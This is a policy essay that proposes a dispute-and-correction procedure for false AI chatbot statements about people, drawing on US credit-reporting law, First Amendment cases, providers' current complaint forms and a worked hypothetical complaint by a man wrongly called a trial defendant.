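The rule that a bureau must delete what it cannot verify is the part of the credit-file model that is hardest to defend for statements about public affairs. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court held that people who sue a newspaper over statements of public concern must prove them false. If an AI provider had to remove every allegation it could not verify, a politician could have a well-founded but unproven allegation removed just by disputing it. Providers might also find it cheaper to block a name than to investigate. A right to add a statement, like the one people have with credit files, could also be open to constitutional challenge, since in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized.

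No court has applied these cases to a duty to correct AI statements. The closest dispute so far is xAI's suit against Colorado, described by Epstein Becker Green. In April 2026, xAI argued that the state's AI law compelled speech by requiring AI systems to avoid different treatment of protected groups. The court suspended enforcement, and Colorado then replaced the law, so the suit is on hold while the state writes new rules. The suit concerns discrimination, so a ruling might have little bearing on false statements of fact.

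The best reply is that defamation law already limits false statements about public figures, and a correction procedure can stay within the same limits. Brian Hood could show OpenAI the court records proving that he was the whistleblower. Once employees had read them, the company would know that the accusation was false, and continuing to spread it would meet the actual malice standard. Requiring the provider to read the evidence and stop making a statement it has found to be false would therefore restrict very little speech that the First Amendment protects, and would be a milder remedy than damages.

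This reply gives stronger support to a duty to investigate than to a duty to delete. A provider should be able to keep an allegation about a public figure or a public event if it accurately attributes the allegation to a reliable source, even if it cannot establish who is right. The credit rule is easier to justify when a chatbot tells a landlord that a tenant was once evicted, because the tenant is a private individual and the answer goes to one person who may act on it. Smith's case falls between the two, because he is a private individual but the Lakeside trial was public. He might have to prove that the accusation is false, which he could do with a court record that lists him as a witness.

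## A workable process for disputing what an AI system says

Smith can already send his court record to the company behind the chatbot. The large providers accept complaints about answers that describe people, mostly because European data protection law requires it. But they promise to do much less than a credit bureau is required to do.

### What providers offer now

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a procedure anyone can use, with or without an account. Smith would submit an online form with links to the chats containing the statement, precise reasons why it is wrong, and proof of identity such as a government ID. OpenAI then weighs nine factors, including accuracy, the person's role in public life, the age of the information and the public interest. A court decision that settles the facts can count in his favor. The guidance sets no deadline.

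OpenAI judges accuracy from what the person sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". That may be enough for Smith, but Arve Hjalmar Holmen would have struggled to find a document proving that he had not murdered his sons. OpenAI also asks for chat links, which are hard to provide for someone who hears about an answer from a landlord, because he would have to get the chatbot to repeat it.

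The form is for removal, but OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* and *US privacy policy* also let people ask for a correction. The company considers these requests "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". Neither policy covers content that OpenAI processes for business customers, such as a tenant screening firm with a product built on its model.

Other providers ask for similar evidence:

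- Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that people may have a right to correction "under certain privacy laws". They can use an online form or a "Report legal issue" option below an answer.
- Anthropic asks for the prompt, screenshots or other details of the answer, and any web addresses it cited. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* promises "a reasonable effort" to correct false output but warns that this may not always be possible. Changes that took effect in July 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, commit the company to answer within a month where the GDPR applies, or up to three months for complex requests.
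- Meta's form accepts only one kind of request, a concern about personal information in an AI answer, according to a guide by the software company Redact.

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) shows that the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, denied 1,066 of them (1.4 percent) and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. Most requests were probably from account holders updating their own details, not from people disputing false statements in ChatGPT's answers, since OpenAI told Max Schrems that same year that it could not correct his birthday. The figures do not separate these two kinds of request, and the only reason OpenAI gives for denials is that it may be unable to verify an account.

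### Proposals for a stronger duty

A provider can't check every answer in advance, but it can act on a particular falsehood once somebody reports it, which is a good reason to make its duty begin with a notice. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes how English judges have disagreed about whether a notice should have that effect. In 2009, a judge held that Google was not the publisher of search snippets that attached words like "scam" to a company's services, even after the company had complained. He reasoned that the process was automatic and that "one cannot merely press a button" to stop the words from ever appearing again. The Court of Appeal later held that Google could become the publisher of a blog it hosted once it had notice.

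Binns and Edwards doubt that the 2009 decision should extend to language models. But the judge's practical point still applies, because no provider can guarantee that a false statement will never reappear. A workable duty would have to require a measured reduction in false answers.

A clickbait website quoted Binns on AI replacing an actor in the Harry Potter films and called him a Cambridge professor, though he teaches at Oxford and could not recall ever speaking to the site. He and Edwards propose combining several methods: removing people's data from later training text, unlearning in batches, and using filters to catch what remains. Where a full remedy would badly damage the model, they would apply a proportionality test based on how serious the harm is. They also want a public duty on providers, and on companies that use their models, to take reasonable care not to spread false output.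 They concede that this duty could conflict with individual rights, since retraining a model for each complaint would use a lot of energy.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, takes a different approach in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He wants regulators to focus on a chatbot's answers instead of its weights. Before answering a question about someone, the system could check for an approved removal request and leave out the information it covers. He thinks stricter rules, such as fines for guessing a celebrity's birthday wrong, would be expensive and could discourage useful products in Europe.

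Binns and Edwards object that filters are brittle and leave the information in the model. Alexander Hanff made the same objection after ChatGPT told people he was dead. OpenAI apparently filtered his name, and he demanded that the company delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

For someone in Smith's position, a check on the chatbot's answers is a better starting point than an edit to the model's weights, because the check can stay in place when the provider trains a new model. But a check on one company's chatbot doesn't cover copies of the model elsewhere, and Christakis leaves products built by other companies for later research.

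### Twelve steps and their models in credit reporting

The process below combines the credit dispute procedure, the proposals above, CNIL's advice on testing and the experiments with corrections. No law requires it, no provider is known to use it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Lesson from credit reporting | Experience with AI statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake and identity | Equifax rejected documents under criteria it did not publish | In use |
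| 2. Repeat the question in varied forms | TransUnion repeated the same check for Jennifer Cushman and got the same result | Used in research; untested as a way to handle complaints |
| 3. Trace the statement | Bureaus must name their sources | Possible for web pages; mostly unsolved for weights |
| 4. Suppress it temporarily | Bureaus must block identity theft entries within four business days | Name blocks in use; narrower suppression untested |
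| 5. Have a person decide | Equifax adopted most furnishers' answers without review | Untested with independent fact-checking |
| 6. Keep a correction record | Bureaus need procedures to stop deleted entries from returning | Researchers have tested retrieved notes, but not for real complaints |
| 7. Retest | A person can order a new report to see what changed | Untested as a condition for closing a complaint |
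| 8. Report the result | Bureaus owe written results and, on request, a description of the check | Untested with test results included |
| 9. Retest each new model | Bureaus must tell people when a deleted entry returns | Untested |
| 10. Notify business customers | A bank must correct its mistake with every nationwide bureau it reported to | Untested |
| 11. Allow an appeal | Half the people in the FTC's follow-up who still saw errors planned to give up | Some providers accept appeals; no known results |
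| 12. Publish statistics | Bureaus' own labels for complaint outcomes proved unreliable | OpenAI publishes only broad totals |

### From complaint to decision

Suppose Smith's landlord shows him a chatbot's answer that calls him the defendant in the Lakeside Motors trial. The numbers in this example are invented. On day 0, Smith sends the provider a photo of the answer and the court record that lists him as a witness. He adds his birth year and town so the provider knows which Daniel Smith he is. If he had no copy of the answer, a description would be enough. The provider replies the next day that his complaint is complete. If anything were missing, the provider would have to tell him what it was.

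The proof of identity a provider requires should depend on the request. If a statement is false, it hardly matters who reports it, because even an impostor who sent in a genuine court record would make the answers more accurate. Identity matters more if the provider would reveal what it holds about Smith or withhold something true. Similarly, CNIL lets organizations ask for supporting documents only when they reasonably doubt that the data belong to the person making the request. For complaints about AI images of a person, Google requires a selfie and checks that a live person is taking it. This makes sense for complaints about someone's face, but a selfie wouldn't show whether Smith was a defendant.

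By day 2, the provider has asked the chatbot 20 questions, each 25 times with web search and 25 times without, which produces 1,000 answers. Some questions contain only Smith's name, some add his town or employer, and some are about the trial but don't name him. An employee reads the answers that mention the trial, about 240 in all, and finds 100 that call Smith the defendant, 40 with web search and 60 without.

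Even if none of the answers in the test had been false, the provider should not have closed the complaint. A system that occasionally gives false answers can still give none during a test, and Smith's photo is evidence of at least one false answer.

Next, the provider looks for the origin of the statement. Of the 40 false answers with web search, 34 cite a blog post that wrongly calls Smith the defendant. The other 66 false answers have no such source. CNIL suggests that a developer could ask people for the addresses of relevant web pages and keep an index of the pages it has collected for training. The provider could use such an index to check whether the blog post was in its training text, though this would not prove that the post had caused the error. The provider should not delay the correction while it looks for the cause.

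On day 3, the provider suppresses the accusation, but not Smith's name, for up to 30 days. A credit bureau can keep reporting an ordinary disputed entry while it investigates, but that is hard to justify for an accusation of crime. Suppression could also help someone hide a true accusation for a month, so it should require some evidence, apply only to serious claims about private individuals, and be available only once for the same claim.

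On day 9, an employee who had no part in developing the chatbot decides the complaint. She reads Smith's document and looks up the court's record, which confirms that he was a witness. She may use a language model to find documents, but she can't treat the chatbot's answer as evidence, because that would repeat the credit bureaus' habit of asking the bank whether its own information was right.

The burden of proof should depend on whether the statement has a source:

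- If neither the provider nor anyone else can find a source, the provider stops making the statement. Holmen would win under this rule without having to prove a negative.
- If there is a source and the statement concerns a private person's private affairs, the provider has to verify it or drop it, as a credit bureau must.
- If there is a reliable source and the matter is public, the person has to show that the statement is false. The provider must still read the evidence and make any inexpensive check that could settle the question.

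A provider could adopt all three rules voluntarily. A US statute might have to limit the first rule to private individuals to satisfy the First Amendment.

### Correcting the answers and testing them again

The provider stops retrieving the blog post and informs its author. On day 12, the provider creates a correction record stating that Daniel Smith, born in 1958, of Dayton, Ohio, testified as a witness in the trial. A program looks for the record whenever a question mentions Smith. This step resembles Christakis's check for approved removal requests, except that it gives the model a true statement to use in its answer.

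The provider then repeats the test with the temporary suppression switched off, so that it measures the correction alone:

| Day | Test | Answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 questions before any correction | 1,000 | 100 |
| 13 | The same questions after the correction | 1,000 | 11 |
| 16 | The same questions and 20 new ones, with draft answers also checked | 2,000 | 2 |

The 11 errors on day 13 are close to the number expected from the experiments with retrieved notes. Dropping the blog post removes 34 of the original 100 errors, and if the model finds and follows the note 84 percent of the time, about 11 of the other 66 remain. Most of these 11 come from questions about the trial that don't mention Smith, so the program never looks for his record. The provider therefore has the program check the names in each draft answer too.

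The new questions on day 16 matter because a provider could otherwise tune its correction to the original 20. The false-answer rate has fallen from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, or two errors in 2,000 answers. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, and this estimate applies only to questions like those in the test. The acceptable rate is a policy choice. A provider might accept one wrong birthday in 100 answers but should keep working if one answer in 100 falsely accuses someone of murder.

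On day 18, Smith receives a written notice of the results. It describes the questions, the errors before and after, the blog post and the remaining risk, and includes instructions for appealing. It should not promise that the statement is gone. The provider also gives him a signed letter confirming that the accusation was false, which he can show to his landlord. Because he has the letter, the provider doesn't have to search other users' conversations for people who saw the accusation.

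The correction record creates a privacy risk. A provider with many complaints will hold a list of people and the worst things its chatbot has claimed about them. Encoding the names would give little protection, because anyone who obtained the list could encode common names the same way and look for matches. It would be safer to keep the accusations and evidence in a separate file that few employees can open, and to give the model only the true statement. The provider can delete its copy of Smith's identity document after checking it. If people supply extra details to identify themselves, CNIL's guidance also forbids using those details for any other purpose.

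CNIL warns that even a secure list can reveal who is on it. If a chatbot answers questions about every witness except Smith, a user may guess that he complained. A note with an ordinary fact about him is less conspicuous than a refusal, but if the accusation was entirely made up, there may be no fact to replace it with.

### New models and other companies' products

On day 140, before releasing a new model, the provider tests it by asking the same 40 questions 50 times each. It finds 36 false answers in 2,000, because the new model follows the note less reliably. The provider rewrites the instructions that accompany the note, and by day 147 the number is down to three. If it released the model without this fix, it would have to notify Smith, just as a credit bureau must notify a consumer when it reinserts a deleted entry.

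Such tests could become expensive. With 10,000 correction records, generating 2,000 answers for each would take 20 million answers per release. The provider could instead start with 200 answers per record, or two million in all, and run the full test only where an error appears. However, 200 answers without an error would not rule out an error rate of up to 1.5 percent. A second language model could read the answers first, as in the test by Monperrus, since the provider already knows which falsehood to look for.

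The provider next turns to its business customers, which may use its model for tenant screening without ever using the public chatbot. CNIL wants providers to give these customers the means to apply filters, and suggests contracts that require the customers to use regularly updated versions. Sending Smith's record to every customer would spread the details of his complaint. The provider could instead run the check on its own servers whenever a customer's product sends a query about him, and tell customers only that the check exists. On day 20 it offers the check to 40 companies whose products answer questions about people, and 33 have switched it on by day 50. The other seven may need it most, so the provider should require it by contract for products used to choose tenants, employees or borrowers.

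This would not work for a model that other companies run on their own computers.

Smith had also asked the provider to stop mentioning him in connection with the trial, and it had refused because his testimony was true and public. He appeals that refusal on day 30. A second employee, who took no part in the first decision, reads the whole file and upholds the refusal on day 41. An appeal must involve a new reading of the evidence, since repeating the first check would probably give the same result.

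Anthropic tells people that they may have a right to appeal by email, and Google's legal help center has a page on appealing its content removal decisions. People in Europe can also go to a data protection authority, but noyb's complaints suggest that this could take years. Providers could jointly pay for an independent panel to hear the cases that their own staff reject. The panel should be able to order a new test, because it could not judge a correction from the provider's description alone.

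Finally, the provider publishes the outcomes of all the complaints it received. It should count false statements separately from changes to account details, and report how many complaints it could reproduce, how it decided them, the error rates before and after, the time taken, and how often errors came back. Smith's complaint would count as one false statement, with its error rate reduced from 10 to 0.1 percent in 18 days and one unsuccessful appeal. Outside auditors should check a random sample of complaints, including rejected ones, because providers could otherwise improve their figures just by relabeling complaints.

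### Unwelcome truths, opinions and public figures

Smith's second request shows why a provider should decide whether a statement is true separately from whether the public should see it. OpenAI's guidance combines these questions by treating accuracy as one of nine factors, none of which is decisive on its own. Read literally, this would let OpenAI keep a false statement because the subject is important. A person who gets a refusal may also not know whether OpenAI thinks the statement is true or merely thinks the public should see it.

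Under a better procedure, the provider would first decide whether the statement is false. If it is, the provider would correct it, whoever the person is. The provider would weigh the person's privacy against the public interest only if the statement is true. Credit bureaus must remove a late payment from a credit report after seven years, and there is a similar case for stopping a chatbot from volunteering a private person's minor conviction from decades ago. The other factors on OpenAI's list, such as the age of the information and whether the person was a child, suit this second decision.

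An employee cannot check whether some statements are true. If a chatbot describes Smith as a difficult colleague, no court record will settle the matter. The courts' test for credit disputes, whether an error is "objectively and readily verifiable", is useful here. The employee should not decide whether Smith is difficult, but can check whether a former manager called him that. If so, the chatbot can attribute the remark to that manager. If nobody made the remark, the provider should treat the statement as unsourced and drop it.

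Public figures should get temporary suppression only if they send a document that plainly contradicts the claim, because suppressing information about them would harm the public more. Christakis argues that a provider may refuse to remove information about someone in public life but must still make every reasonable effort to remove what is inaccurate. Brian Hood, for example, could have required the provider to correct the claim that he went to prison for bribery, but not to block questions about the bribery case. A block would also have hidden his role as the whistleblower, which is to his credit.

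### Mass filings

Credit bureaus receive huge numbers of disputes and complaints, and a free procedure for disputing AI statements would probably attract many too. Reputation management firms could use language models to write thousands of complaints for clients who want true stories removed. The GDPR lets a provider refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but the provider needs a way to recognize them.

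Credit bureaus seem to have screened out many valid complaints because of their wording, so a provider should instead group complaints by the statement they dispute. If 500 people object to the same false answer about a mayor, one test is enough for all of them. A repeated complaint without new evidence can get a short reply, as long as someone properly examined the first one.

Even honest complaints take time to review. Smith's case produced 4,000 answers by day 16. If about a quarter mention the trial and an employee needs half a minute to read each of those, the reading takes eight hours. The clerks in Cushman's case had six minutes for an entire dispute. At eight hours each, the 76,626 correction requests that OpenAI received in 2024 would occupy about 320 people full time, and most of those requests probably had nothing to do with ChatGPT's answers. A large provider could afford that.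 But if complaints arrived as fast as disputes do at Equifax, about 765,000 a month, they would occupy nearly 39,000 people.

The full test therefore has to be reserved for accusations of crime, fraud, abuse and other serious harm, and for answers that an employer, lender or landlord may use to turn someone down. For a wrong birthday or university, 100 answers and a quick check against a reliable document would usually be enough. A filing fee would also reduce complaints, but it would deter people with little money, who are the least able to sue if the provider does nothing.
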